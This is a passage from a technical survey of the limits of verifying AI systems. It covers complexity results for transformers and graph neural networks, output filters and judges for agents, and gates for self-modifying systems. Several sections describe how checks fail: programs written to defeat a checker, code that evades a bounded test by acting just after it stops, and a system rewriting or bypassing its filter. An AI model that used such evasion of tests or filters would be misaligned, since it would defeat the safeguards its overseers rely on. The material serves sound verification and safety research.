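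For a window of s tokens, with s written in unary, deciding whether a given decoder ever produces a forbidden token from a given prompt is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether it avoids that token at every window length is co-RE-complete, by the same reduction from the halting problem used for programs with n bits of memory. An encoder with fixed-width numbers has to compress a long input into a few averages within a fixed number of layers, whereas a decoder can work through the tokens it has written one at a time, for as many steps as it needs.

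| Network | Input or window | Bits per number | Deciding whether a violation exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Any length | Growing with the logarithm of the length | RE-complete |
| Encoder | At most n tokens, n in unary | Exact arithmetic | NP-complete |
| Encoder | At most n tokens, n in binary | Exact arithmetic | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Encoder with periodic position codes | Any length | Fixed | In NEXPTIME |
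| Encoder with ordered, single-position attention | Any length | Fixed | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Decoder with notes | s tokens, s in unary | Fixed | PSPACE-complete |
| Decoder with notes | Every window length | Fixed | RE-complete |

The difficulty of verification also depends on the length of the chain of thought. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal on decoders whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. With chains of thought of polynomial length, these decoders can solve exactly the problems in P. If the prompt is also limited to polynomial length, a prompt that leads to a forbidden answer is a certificate that can be checked by running the decoder, so deciding whether such a prompt exists is in NP. The PSPACE-complete case requires chains that can become exponentially longer than the window.

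Li and Wang chose their decoder's weights by hand and used hardmax. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that transformers with softmax and a chain of thought can perform universal computation. It connects this result to an idealised training procedure that, given all inputs up to a large enough length, settles on transformers that are also correct on longer ones. Actual training offers no such guarantee. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also covers decoders that summarise their notes. The precision its constructions need for attention weights grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the simulated machine's time or memory. For $10^{18}$ steps, this value is about 6.

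Some Turing machines can run any program, so Li and Wang's construction also gives a single decoder that can run any program placed in its prompt. A defender of Gumbau Mezquita could cite this decoder as a concrete example of the fixed system with varying instructions. No algorithm can decide, for every prompt, whether the decoder would ever produce a forbidden token given a long enough window. But the result does not show that trained language models execute every prompt faithfully.

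### Deployed language models

A deployed language model has a fixed window and fixed-width numbers, so it is not strictly Turing-complete, as Agarwal acknowledges. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example window length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full window of that length can hold any of $10^{1{,}280{,}000}$ different texts. If the model always picks the most likely next token and drops the oldest one when the window is full, it is a finite deterministic machine, like the computers running the Goldbach program. An algorithm can therefore decide whether the model ever produces a forbidden token, though not necessarily in a practical amount of time.

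The verification problem again covers all sizes if the guarantee must hold for the same design with every longer context window. A developer who sells a model with a 256,000-token window can certify that configuration alone, but the certificate might not apply to a version with a million-token window.

The same question also arises if the window stays fixed but the model can read and write files. To simulate a Turing machine, the model then only has to apply a finite table of rules to what it reads, and the files serve as the tape. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans showed that Google's language model Flan-U-PaLM could do this when connected to an external memory. With suitable prompts, its outputs reproduced the rules of a universal Turing machine without any change to its weights. For systems of this kind, verifying safety for every amount of storage is co-RE-complete, even though the model never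 grows. A fixed storage limit makes the problem decidable again, but the verifier then has to account for the contents of the files as well as the text in the window.

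## Graph neural networks on graphs of every size

Graph neural networks take a graph as input instead of a sequence of tokens. The graph may be a molecule, with atoms as vertices and bonds as edges, or a social network, with accounts as vertices. Chemists use graph neural networks to predict whether a molecule is toxic, and social media companies use them to recommend accounts.

Each vertex starts with a label, a list of numbers that describes it. In every layer, each vertex receives a new label, which depends on its current label and the sum of its neighbours' labels. Schwarzentruber (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks*, writes the label of vertex u after layer t as

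$$x_t(u)=\alpha\Bigl(A_t\,x_{t-1}(u)+B_t\sum_{v\in E(u)}x_{t-1}(v)+b_t\Bigr),$$

where E(u) is the set of neighbours of u, the matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ and the vector $b_t$ contain the learned weights, and α is a function such as ReLU. After the last layer, a *node classifier* gives a yes or no answer about one chosen vertex. A *graph classifier* adds up the final labels of all the vertices and gives an answer about the whole graph.

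The weights of a graph neural network do not depend on the number of vertices, so the same network can process a molecule with three atoms or one with thousands. A safety guarantee for the network should therefore cover graphs of every size. If we treat the input graph as part of the environment, each graph is a separate configuration, and verifying the network on all of them is an all-sizes problem.

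Graph neural networks on graphs of every size are the closest machine learning comes to the setting of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. A graph is a finite structure with one binary relation, which is all the theorem requires. Gumbau Mezquita has to interpret finite structures as hardware, but here they are the network's inputs.

### Exact arithmetic

*Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every graph classifier, whether some graph makes it output 0. The result assumes exact arithmetic and places no limit on the size of the graph. Like the Coq proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem, the proof starts from the Post correspondence problem, a domino puzzle.

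The dominoes 1/10 and 01/1 spell 101 on both the top and the bottom. A graph can represent this solution with two chains of three vertices, one for the top string and one for the bottom, each labelled 1, 0, 1. Additional edges join the chains where each domino begins. The first domino begins at the first vertex of both chains, and the second begins at the second vertex of the top chain and the third vertex of the bottom chain. With further vertices and label entries, each vertex can check its own part of the solution by comparing its label with the sum over its neighbours.

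The network performs these checks by computing penalties. For whole numbers x and m, the expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-m)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-m-1)$$

is 0 if x is at most m, and 1 otherwise. As with the final average in the transformer tiling proof, the sum of the penalties over all the vertices is 0 only if every check succeeds. Some graph therefore gives the output 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

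One can search for such a graph by checking all unlabelled graphs in order of size. For each one, an algorithm for feedforward networks can decide whether any labels lead to the output 0. Deciding whether a graph classifier avoids a given output on every graph is therefore co-RE-complete. Sälzer and Lange adapt the construction to show that no algorithm can decide whether a classifier always assigns a given set of graphs to the right class.

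### What a node classifier depends on

Sälzer and Lange show that verifying node classifiers becomes decidable if no vertex has more than d neighbours, even with exact arithmetic and graphs of any size.

In a network with k layers, the answer for a vertex depends only on vertices at most k steps away. We can redraw this part of the graph as a tree, with the chosen vertex as the root, its neighbours as the first level, their other neighbours as the second, and so on for k levels. If two routes lead to the same vertex, the tree contains two copies of it. The network gives the root the same answer as it gave the chosen vertex in the graph, because each copy passes on the same label as the original.

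A carbon atom has at most four neighbours. With d = 4 and three layers, the tree has at most 1 + 4 + 12 + 36 = 53 vertices. There are finitely many shapes of this size, and for each shape the whole computation is an ordinary feedforward network whose inputs are the labels of all the vertices. An algorithm can check them one by one. Like the token rings, these networks have a cutoff: if a violation occurs on a graph of any size, one also occurs on a tree with at most 53 vertices. The cutoff depends on the number of layers and neighbours but not on the weights. (The tree has to be deeper if the requirement mentions vertices more than three steps away.)

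Sälzer and Lange point out that verification becomes undecidable again if the requirement can specify a graph in which one vertex has an edge to every other. That vertex can then collect the penalties from the whole graph, so a node classifier can compute what a graph classifier computes.

### From a network to a formula

Real networks use fixed-width arithmetic. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* shows that, with such arithmetic, verifying node classifiers is decidable even if vertices can have any number of neighbours. The method combines the network and the requirement into one formula that describes a violation, then searches for a graph with a vertex that satisfies it.

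*Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognises dogs. The vertices of its input graph are people, animals, legs and so on, and an edge means "has". One requirement is that every vertex the network classifies as a dog is an animal.

Suppose a very simple network gives a vertex 10 points if it is an animal and one point for each leg, and classifies it as a dog if it has at least 14 points. The labels "animal" and "leg" are 0 or 1, and nothing has itself as a part. A violation is a vertex that satisfies

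$$10\cdot\text{animal}+\sum\text{leg}\;\ge\;14\quad\text{and}\quad\text{animal}=0,$$

where the sum runs over everything the vertex has. A banquet table with 14 legs satisfies both conditions, so the network is unsafe. The smallest graph that reveals this has 15 vertices, and an exhaustive test of all smaller graphs would find nothing wrong.

The *truncated ReLU* function α(x) limits x to the range from 0 to 1. The number c = α(Σ leg − 3) is 1 for a vertex with at least four legs and 0 otherwise. If the network instead classifies a vertex as a dog when α(animal + c − 1) is 1, the formula for a violation has no solution, because setting animal = 0 gives α(c − 1), which is 0 for any number of legs. This argument therefore covers graphs of every size.

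Chernobrovkin and colleagues also suggest checking that the network can accept a three-legged dog, which means checking whether some graph satisfies the formula "the network classifies the vertex as a dog, and the vertex has at most three legs". Neither version passes, but replacing 3 with 2 in the definition of c fixes this.

### Why polynomial memory is enough

For larger networks, the search first guesses every intermediate result at the chosen vertex. It then goes through the vertex's neighbours one at a time, guessing each neighbour's values and adding them to running totals. Before moving on, it checks that neighbour in the same way, including the neighbour's own neighbours, and then keeps only the totals. It therefore stores only one path through the tree at a time, and that path is no longer than the number of layers. Savitch's method then replaces the guesses with an exhaustive search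 that still uses only polynomial memory.

A vertex may have any number of neighbours, but the argument for shortening long inputs to fixed-width transformers also applies here. With m running totals of b bits each, the search needs to consider at most $2^{bm}$ neighbours per vertex.

If a violation exists, the search produces a graph that shows it. In an example from *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, a graph neural network for detecting bots on a social network scores each account by dividing the number of messages it sends per minute by 125. Every account that sends at least 100 messages per minute scores at least 0.8, so a requirement that such accounts score at least 0.6 holds on every graph. If the requirement is 0.9, the method finds a counterexample in which an account sends 100 messages per minute and has four friends who send 250 each, though the friends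 do not affect its score.

The problem is also PSPACE-hard, by a reduction from deciding whether a formula with "for all" and "there exists" over 0 and 1 is true. A network can check that a vertex has one neighbour where the first variable is 0 and another where it is 1, that each of these has two neighbours for the second variable, and so on. Any graph that meets these conditions has a branch for every combination of values. The network evaluates the formula at the ends of the branches and combines the results layer by layer. For 300 variables, the tree of branches has more than $2^{300}$ vertices, but the network needs only polynomially many layers.

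Three-bit numbers are enough for this proof, and no vertex needs more than two neighbours. The hardness therefore comes from the number of layers. If a constant bounds the number of layers and the bound on the number of neighbours is written in unary, deciding whether a violation exists is in NP, because the tree is a certificate of polynomial size.

### Global readout

Many graph networks also use a *global readout*, a term added in every layer that depends on the sum of the labels over all vertices. Chernobrovkin and colleagues prove that, for these networks, deciding whether a violation exists is NEXPTIME-complete. Deciding whether the network is safe is complete for coNEXPTIME, the same class with yes and no answers swapped.

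A readout adds little computation to running the network. One could compute it as another sum over neighbours by adding a second kind of edge between every pair of vertices. But a readout makes verification harder because the tree argument no longer works. If two dogs have the same owner, we can give each dog its own copy of the owner without changing the answers of a network that has no readout. The copy adds a person to the graph, though, and this can change the answers of a network with a readout.

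A network with a readout can therefore require two routes to lead to the same vertex, which is needed to build a grid. In the hardness proof, each grid vertex has a row number and a column number of n bits each. Moving north increases the row number by one, and moving east increases the column number by one. The readout limits the number of grid vertices to $2^n\times 2^n$ (about a million for n = 10), so each pair of coordinates has only one vertex. Going north and then east must therefore end at the same vertex as going east and then north. The network can then check a tiling of the grid, and the tiling can record an exponentially long run of a Turing machine.

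The readout has to count up to $2^{2n}$, so the proof needs numbers with at least $2n$ bits. With 8-bit numbers, the proof can only produce grids of up to 16 × 16, so it does not show that such networks are this hard to verify. The PSPACE-hardness proof, however, applies even to networks with three-bit numbers.

Chernobrovkin and colleagues decide the problem by sorting vertices into types according to the values of all their intermediate results. The algorithm then searches for a number of vertices of each of the exponentially many types that makes all the sums correct. It assumes that the hardware adds numbers in a fixed order and that adding a number k times gives the same result as multiplying it by k. Some fixed-point formats satisfy the second assumption, but floating-point arithmetic does not.

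Fixed-width arithmetic is not always necessary for decidability. Chernobrovkin and colleagues show that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete for networks with integer weights, labels of 0 and 1, and truncated ReLU, even if the sums can grow without limit. Every layer turns the sums back into labels of 0 and 1, so no vertex can pass on a large number.

### A limit on the number of vertices

If the graph can have at most N vertices, with N written in unary, deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, with or without a readout. The problem is in NP because a violating graph serves as the certificate. It is NP-hard even for a single vertex, because a network can encode any formula built with "and", "or" and "not".

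Chernobrovkin and colleagues built a prototype verifier for this case. It translates a trained network into a C program and passes it to ESBMC, an existing tool for checking software. For a network with one layer and two numbers per vertex, checking all graphs with one vertex took 16.8 seconds. Checking all graphs with two vertices took 5,421 seconds (about an hour and a half), more than 300 times as long. The graphs used to train such networks had 40 to 50 vertices.

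The prototype was faster on a small test network with three layers and three numbers per vertex. The time rose from 0.09 seconds for one vertex to 32.7 seconds for six, even though six vertices allow about 69 billion sets of edges. Chernobrovkin and colleagues describe the growth for the trained network as exponential, but they measured only two sizes, which is too few to establish a rate. They also used a direct translation, which they present as a baseline for better methods. Still, a verifier that needs 90 minutes for two vertices is too slow for the graphs these networks process.

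They also measured how much accuracy a network loses when it uses fewer bits, on graphs of interacting proteins that average around 2,200 vertices. Converting the weights from 32 bits to 8 made the stored network 74% smaller and changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. In a separate test that simulated rounding at different widths, each step down to 6 bits lowered accuracy by at most 3 points, although losses from several steps can add up. The largest drop was 7 points, when one network went from 5 bits to 4. Low-precision networks can thus be accurate enough to use, but verifying them still takes a lot of computation.

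### PSPACE as the cost of covering every size

| Network | Graphs | Numbers | Deciding whether a violation exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classifier | Any size | Exact | RE-complete |
| Node classifier | Any size, at most d neighbours per vertex | Exact | Decidable |
| Node classifier without readout | Any size | Fixed width | PSPACE-complete |
| Node classifier with readout | Any size | Fixed width | NEXPTIME-complete |
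| Node classifier with or without readout | At most N vertices, N in unary | Fixed width | NP-complete |

In Gumbau Mezquita's Theorem 6, checking one finite structure is PSPACE-hard, and checking all of them is co-RE-complete. For fixed-width node classifiers without a readout, the complexity of checking every finite graph is PSPACE, and it drops to NP when the number of vertices is limited. A proof that verifying some type of AI system is PSPACE-hard therefore does not by itself show whether the difficulty comes from a single size or from covering all sizes.

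The decidable ring systems avoided Trakhtenbrot's theorem because rings are a narrow family of structures. Here the input can be any finite graph, but the verifier has to check a narrower set of properties. A first-order sentence can require a grid large enough to record a halting run of any length. A fixed-width network without a readout cannot require two routes to meet, and one with a readout can require grids of at most exponential size.

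Allowing arbitrary first-order requirements would make the problem undecidable again, even for a trivial network. If a network answers yes to every input but is required to answer no whenever the graph satisfies a given first-order sentence, it meets the requirement exactly when that sentence has no finite model, which no algorithm can decide in general. The undecidability here comes entirely from the requirement. Theorem 6 allows every PFP sentence as a specification, so its second clause would hold even if the only AI system always gave the same answer.

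## Restricting AI systems to programs that halt

A network that gives the same answer to every input can be impossible to verify if the requirements are complicated enough, but general programs can be impossible to verify even when the requirements are very simple. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, as long as the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it while others lack it. This covers "outputs 7 for some input" but not "has fewer than 1,000 characters", which concerns the program's text. The proof reduces the halting problem to the property. A program that runs forever without output either has the property or lacks it, and some program q differs from it in this respect. Given a machine M and an input w, we can write a new program that simulates M on w and, if the simulation halts,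 behaves like q. If M halts on w, the new program computes the same thing as q. Otherwise it runs forever without output. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore also decide the halting problem.

### Systems that always stop

The programs in Rice's proof may run forever. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose excluding such programs. They accept that no algorithm can test arbitrary AI systems for alignment. They argue that developers should instead build systems whose design guarantees alignment, starting with a guarantee that the system halts.

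A *judge* J is a program that represents human values. It takes an input i and an output o, and returns 1 if the output is acceptable for that input and 0 otherwise. An AI system M is aligned if J(i, M(i)) = 1 for every input i.

An ordinary feedforward network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its inputs have L bits, one can run the network on all $2^L$ of them and apply the judge to each result. Melo and colleagues call this decidable but intractable. They suggest about $2^{80}$ steps as a limit for what is tractable. A computer that tested $10^{18}$ inputs per second would need two weeks for $2^{80}$ inputs. But 80 bits hold only ten characters of plain text, and an eleventh would raise the time to almost ten years.

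Developers could also assemble a system from verified parts. They would start with a finite set of models that have the required property and a finite set of operations that preserve it, so every system built from these would also have the property. For example, each layer of a network finishes in finite time, so any finite stack of layers does too. However, chaining parts does not preserve every property. A part that doubles its input never outputs more than twice what it receives, but two such parts in a row output four times the original input.

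A system built from programs that halt can still run forever if it calls them in a loop. For example, a language model might never produce the token that ends its answer, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of tokens, but an agent program may then call the model again and again without end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a utility function R(s) − C(t), in which the penalty C for running until time t eventually exceeds any reward R. They describe this as a mathematical guarantee of halting, but it is weaker than the counter because the system stops only if it actually maximises this utility, and it is uncertain whether an AI system pursues the objective its designers gave it.

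### The filter

Nobody has to check all $2^L$ inputs in advance if a filter checks each output as it appears. For every input i, the designers choose a default output d(i) that the judge accepts, such as a refusal to answer. The filtered system is

$$F(i)=\begin{cases}M(i) & \text{if } J(i,M(i))=1,\\ d(i) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Whatever F releases, the judge accepts. If the output is M(i), the judge has just approved it, and if it is d(i), the judge approves it by the choice of d. This proof does not mention the length of the input, the size of the network or the amount of memory, so it holds at every size. (On a machine too small to run the judge, the filter has to release nothing.)

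Melo and colleagues apply the filter to systems that are certain to halt, but the filter doesn't need that condition to enforce a safety property. If M runs forever on some input, it never produces an output, so it can't produce a bad one. Halting matters only for the separate requirement that the user gets an answer. A time limit on M, after which the filter returns the default, would meet that requirement without any proof about M.

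Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies such filters for AI agents that send emails, move money and edit files. One example rule limits how much the agent may transfer to any one recipient in a day. Suppose the limit is $500 and the agent proposes transfers of $300, $250 and $150 to the same person. The filter allows the first, blocks the second because the total would reach $550, and allows the third, for a total of $450. The total starts at zero and no step can take it past $500, so the rule is an inductive invariant and holds after any number of proposals from any agent. The judge must keep a record of earlier transfers. If it assessed each one separately, it would approve $300 every time, and an agent could exceed the limit by looping.

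The argument depends on the judge being correct, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. Adding up transfers is easy, but another of Ray's rules forbids emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list, and only a fallible classifier can tell whether a text contains personal data. The proof then shows that the classifier accepts every email the agent sends, which is weaker than showing that every email follows the rule. Ray shows that for any given rate of missed violations there is a lowest possible rate of wrongly blocked actions, which combining classifiers that use the same information cannot reduce. This result applies to a single decision. An agent may respond to a block by trying something else, so error rates measured before the classifier starts blocking actions may not hold afterwards.

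Ray proves that a filter with correct information can enforce a rule without ever interfering with an agent that obeys it if and only if the rule is a safety property, some agent can satisfy it, and an algorithm can determine whether a finite run has already broken it. The rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not meet these conditions. A filter that lets a payment through cannot take the money back if no confirmation comes, and a filter that blocks the payment interferes with agents that would have confirmed.

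Finally, the default has to be safe. In Ray's model it always is, because a blocked action has no effect on the outside world and so cannot break a prohibition. But in a car heading for a wall, sending no command to the brakes is dangerous. The designers then need a safe default for every situation the car can reach, and may have to prove that one exists.

### Whether halting only moves the problem

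In reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita assumes that every AI system halts and has only finitely many inputs. A claim about any one configuration is then decidable, though possibly PSPACE-hard, but a claim about all configurations is still co-RE-complete by his Corollary 2. A system that modifies itself may also produce the next configuration, which the old certificate does not cover.

Guaranteeing that a program halts on every input does not make it decidable whether the program ever produces a forbidden output. Pérez-Acle shows this by constructing a program p for any machine M and input w. Given a number n, p simulates M on w for n steps and outputs 1 if the simulation has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, but if 1 is the forbidden output, p is safe on all inputs exactly when M never halts on w. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive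 functions* (Matos, 2016) proves the corresponding result for programs in which the number of repetitions of every loop is fixed before the loop starts. Such programs always halt, and deciding whether one of them outputs 0 on every input is co-RE-complete.

Melo and colleagues write that once halting is decidable, other non-trivial properties are decidable too. This is true if the input length is fixed, because one can run the system on every input, but false if inputs can be of any length.

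Halting still makes some properties easier to check, because Rice's theorem no longer applies, as Matos notes. Whether a program outputs 0 on input 5 is undecidable for programs in general, but if the program always halts, one can run it and see. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, shows that even some properties involving infinitely many inputs become decidable. One such property is defined using a numbered list of all the programs in a language that allows only halting ones. A program has the property if, for every n, some program numbered n or lower gives the same first n outputs as it does. Program 1,000 needs checking only for n below 1,000, because from then on it is among the programs it is compared with and matches itself. Few useful safety requirements are of this kind, and "never outputs 1" is not one of them.

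### Self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification by an operator Φ that turns a program into its next version. His Theorem 7 states that, for certain operators and properties, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its next version agree on the property, meaning both have it or both lack it. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this agreement. From Theorem 7 he derives Corollary 4, which states that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will have the property, even when the current program is known to have it.

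The corollary does not follow, and his own example contradicts it. In that example, the property is that a program gives an output for every input, and Φ turns each program into one that gives no output for any input except possibly 0. The next version never has the property, so a program known to have it now will always lose it. The undecidable question in this example is whether the current program has the property.

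A different example supports his conclusion. The same programs p output only 0 and 1, so all of them are safe if 2 is the forbidden output. If self-modification adds 1 to every output, the next version still halts on every input, but it outputs 2 on some input exactly when M halts on w. No algorithm can therefore decide, for all these programs, whether the next version is safe, even though the current one is.

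If a filter after the program replaces any 2 with a 0, the next version is safe whether or not M halts, and so is every later one, however many times the system modifies itself. The two-case argument for F proves this, because it does not depend on which version is running. The system never has to stop changing what it computes, although Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped can keep its certificate. He acknowledges that restricting the permitted modifications avoids Theorem 7, but says that it reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. In this example, the system loses only the ability to output 2.

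The guarantee ends if the system rewrites the filter or acts through a channel that bypasses it. The designers therefore have to prove that no version of the system can do either. They can restrict access by running the filter on separate hardware, for example. Because the proof concerns only what each version can access, they do not need to predict what future versions will compute.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a small system built along these lines. No action can take place without a single-use token from a control component. The part that proposes improvements can write only policy rules, so it cannot alter the component that judges it. Stricter rules take effect automatically, while looser ones need a person's approval. A search through all 291 states of a simplified model found no way to act without a token, and the core conditions stayed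 the same through six further releases. The search does not cover the full code, but Soni also replays recorded runs through the model to detect differences between the model and the code.

A gate that uses a statistical classifier to judge each proposed modification is weaker because its errors add up. If it has a constant 0.1% chance of accepting an unsafe change, it will accept on average one in every thousand unsafe proposals for as long as the system keeps changing. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) concludes that, under certain assumptions, such gates cannot keep the total risk bounded while accepting an unlimited number of improvements. A filter on actions does not have to judge the modifications.

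### What a time limit achieves

A filter works well when it can evaluate an action by inspecting it. But an AI assistant may output a program, and a filter that must approve the program before it runs has to predict what it will do, which brings back the undecidable problem. One remedy is to stop every program after T steps and check only whether it performs a forbidden action before then. This is decidable but, as mentioned earlier, a filter that is always right needs about T steps on some program.

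Pérez-Acle's proof adapts the halting argument to programs with a time limit. It supposes that a checker D always answers correctly and finishes well before T steps. A program $d_T$, which can access its own code through a standard construction, runs D on that code with the time limit T. Then $d_T$ performs the forbidden action if D returns "safe" and stops without performing it if D returns "unsafe". Because D finishes early, $d_T$ has time to act before step T, so either answer is wrong. A correct checker must therefore spend about T steps on $d_T$, up to a constant factor for the overhead of running one program inside another.

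The code of $d_T$ hardly grows with T, because a limit of a trillion steps takes only 13 digits to write. The checker's running time is therefore exponential in the length of its input. This result needs no unproved assumption, unlike the claim that PSPACE-hard problems take more than polynomial time.

Pérez-Acle connects it to finite machines by setting T to $2^m$, since a program that uses m bits of memory either performs the forbidden action within about that many steps or never does. The proof does not show that checking such programs takes about $2^m$ steps, although his discussion suggests that it does. The program $d_T$ has to run the checker, which may need more than m bits, so $d_T$ may not fit on the machine. A proof that programs with m bits of memory take exponential time to check would also show that P is smaller than PSPACE, which has not been proved.

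He does prove that a checker that is right about every program with m bits of memory must use at least m bits, minus a constant that depends on the checker's code. Roughly twice the program's memory is enough, because simulating the program takes m bits and counting its steps takes about m more. The checker therefore need not be much larger than the machine it checks, whereas Melo and colleagues had argued that verifying any computer takes a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to verify it, and so on. The check is impractical because of the time it takes.

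In the worst case, then, checking a program in advance saves almost nothing compared with running it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden action if the program attempts it. The sandbox is a filter in the sense of Melo and colleagues. It blocks the action without predicting whether the program will attempt it, so there is no prediction for $d_T$ to contradict.

### A list of programs to admit

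A check can be both fast and sound if it may turn away some safe programs. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, described earlier, does this with a list A that satisfies

$$O\subseteq A\subseteq P,$$

where O contains the programs it is obliged to admit and P contains all the permitted ones. If an algorithm can decide whether a program is on the list, every program gets an answer. If an algorithm can only confirm membership, some programs outside the list may wait forever.

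His simplest example is the list of all two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. All of them are safe, and a gatekeeper can recognise them by reading the code. It rejects $d_T$ because $d_T$ is not on the list, without working out what it would do. The Linux kernel uses a broader list for eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside the kernel. Its verifier admits only those it can prove safe. In *proof-carrying code*, the programmer supplies a safety proof, and the recipient only has to check it.

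The drawback is that the gatekeeper refuses some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many on tiny machines, for which exact answers are easy to compute. Among three-state machines, a list of those that contain no forbidden action included 71.9% of the safe ones. Among five-state machines, of which there were more than five million to classify, it included 47.3%. This list is about as crude as possible, and a better one would exclude fewer safe machines. But if the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, no list will work, because A would have to equal P and no algorithm can confirm membership in P.

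A sound gatekeeper that relies on checkable certificates always misses some safe program. One example is a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the gatekeeper would have certified an unsafe program. Because the gatekeeper is sound, no such certificate exists, so the search never ends and the program is safe. Pérez-Acle built this program for four simple checkers. None certified it, and it took no forbidden action in 100,000 steps. It was 938 to 949 characters longer than the checker it was written against.

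### Random programs and hostile ones

These proofs rely on programs written to defeat a particular checker. To see how often ordinary programs defeat a checker, Pérez-Acle generated random programs for a simple machine. Its instructions load, copy, compare and count numbers, jump to other instructions, publish a value or perform the forbidden action. He drew 200,000 programs at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, or 2.2 million in all. A bounded test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if it had not performed the forbidden action by then.

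Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and at every program length the median violation came between the second and sixth steps. Violations tended to come later in longer programs. An eight-step test caught every unsafe program with four instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. For programs with 24 instructions, a 16-step test missed 2.9% of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all program lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

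The true error rates may be somewhat higher. Pérez-Acle counted a program only if he could establish for certain whether it was safe, for instance because it halted or returned to an earlier state. A program that violates the rule very late is more likely to have been excluded than one that does so on the third step.

The same kinds of test failed against programs designed to defeat them. Pérez-Acle wrote eight checkers and, for each one, a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. He tried eight time limits T, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for all T steps was right every time, but it needed T + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong at every limit. One of them ran the program for T/2 steps and passed it, and the program then performed the forbidden action at step T/2 + 3. Others searched the code for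 the forbidden instruction or judged the program by its length.

Random programs were enough to cause lasting errors in testing one kind of requirement. The rule was that a program must publish the same values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1. The test ran the program once for each value of the bit and compared what it had published after a fixed number of steps. From 64 steps onwards, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, and running it for longer did not help. All 5,434 programs wrongly rejected at 4,096 steps publish the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run is ahead of the other wherever the test stops. This rule is not a safety property of a single run, and neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed.

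The random programs suggest that, for prohibitions, a short test is usually right about code that nobody wrote to evade it. They do not show how often an AI system's code would pass a test and misbehave later, because that code is not random. Evading a bounded test does not require knowledge of the checker. In one of Pérez-Acle's templates, a program counts down from a chosen number d and performs the forbidden action at step 2d + 3. If d is 1,000, the action happens at step 2,003, and a test that stops after 2,000 steps will miss it.

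## Protocols and circuits that have been verified

Engineers have proved some protocols safe for every number of computers, and they regularly prove properties of circuits with too many states to list. Both kinds of proof usually rely on an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, stays true after every step and rules out the bad event.

### Forks and philosophers

The dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965, is a standard small example. In it, n philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the left fork first, each may end up holding one fork and waiting forever for the other.

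In *Computing Parameterized Invariants of Parameterized Petri Nets* (2022), Esparza, Raskin and Welzel verify a version that avoids this deadlock. Philosopher i sits between forks i and i + 1, except that the last philosopher, n − 1, sits between forks n − 1 and 0. Each philosopher i takes fork i first and then the other, except philosopher 0, who takes fork 1 first and then fork 0. After eating, a philosopher returns both forks at once. The safety requirement is that the philosophers never reach a state in which none of them can act.

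The invariant is that every fork is either on the table or held by exactly one philosopher. A thinking philosopher holds no forks, a waiting one holds the first, and an eating one holds both. The invariant is true at the start, when everyone is thinking. Philosophers take forks only from the table and return them to it, so the invariant stays true after every step, for any number n of philosophers.

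It also rules out deadlock. Assume n is at least 3, since the case of two philosophers is easy to check by hand. If someone is eating, that philosopher can return the forks. If nobody is eating, fork 0 must be on the table, because both of its neighbours take it second and so hold it only while eating. If philosopher n − 1 is waiting, the missing fork is fork 0, which is free to take. If philosopher n − 1 is thinking, fork n − 1 is also on the table, because its only other user takes it second, so philosopher n − 1 can take it. Some philosopher can therefore always move, and the length of the argument does not depend on n.

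The requirement "somebody can move" would not work as an invariant by itself. Suppose fork 0 has vanished from a table of three. Somebody can move while everyone is thinking, but once philosopher 0 has taken fork 1 and philosopher 2 has taken fork 2, nobody can. Forks do not vanish in the real protocol, but the proof has to include that fact. Finding such missing facts is usually the hard part of the proof.

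Esparza and colleagues automate much of this search. When a user guesses how to generalise from small tables to all tables, their method produces five families of equations that amount to the invariant above. The fully automatic version produces ten. Like every sound method for this undecidable problem, it fails to verify some safe systems.

### When a computer can check the invariant

Let Init describe the starting states, T the possible steps and P the requirement. A condition I is an inductive invariant that proves P if

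$$\mathit{Init}\rightarrow I,\qquad I\wedge T\rightarrow I',\qquad I\rightarrow P,$$

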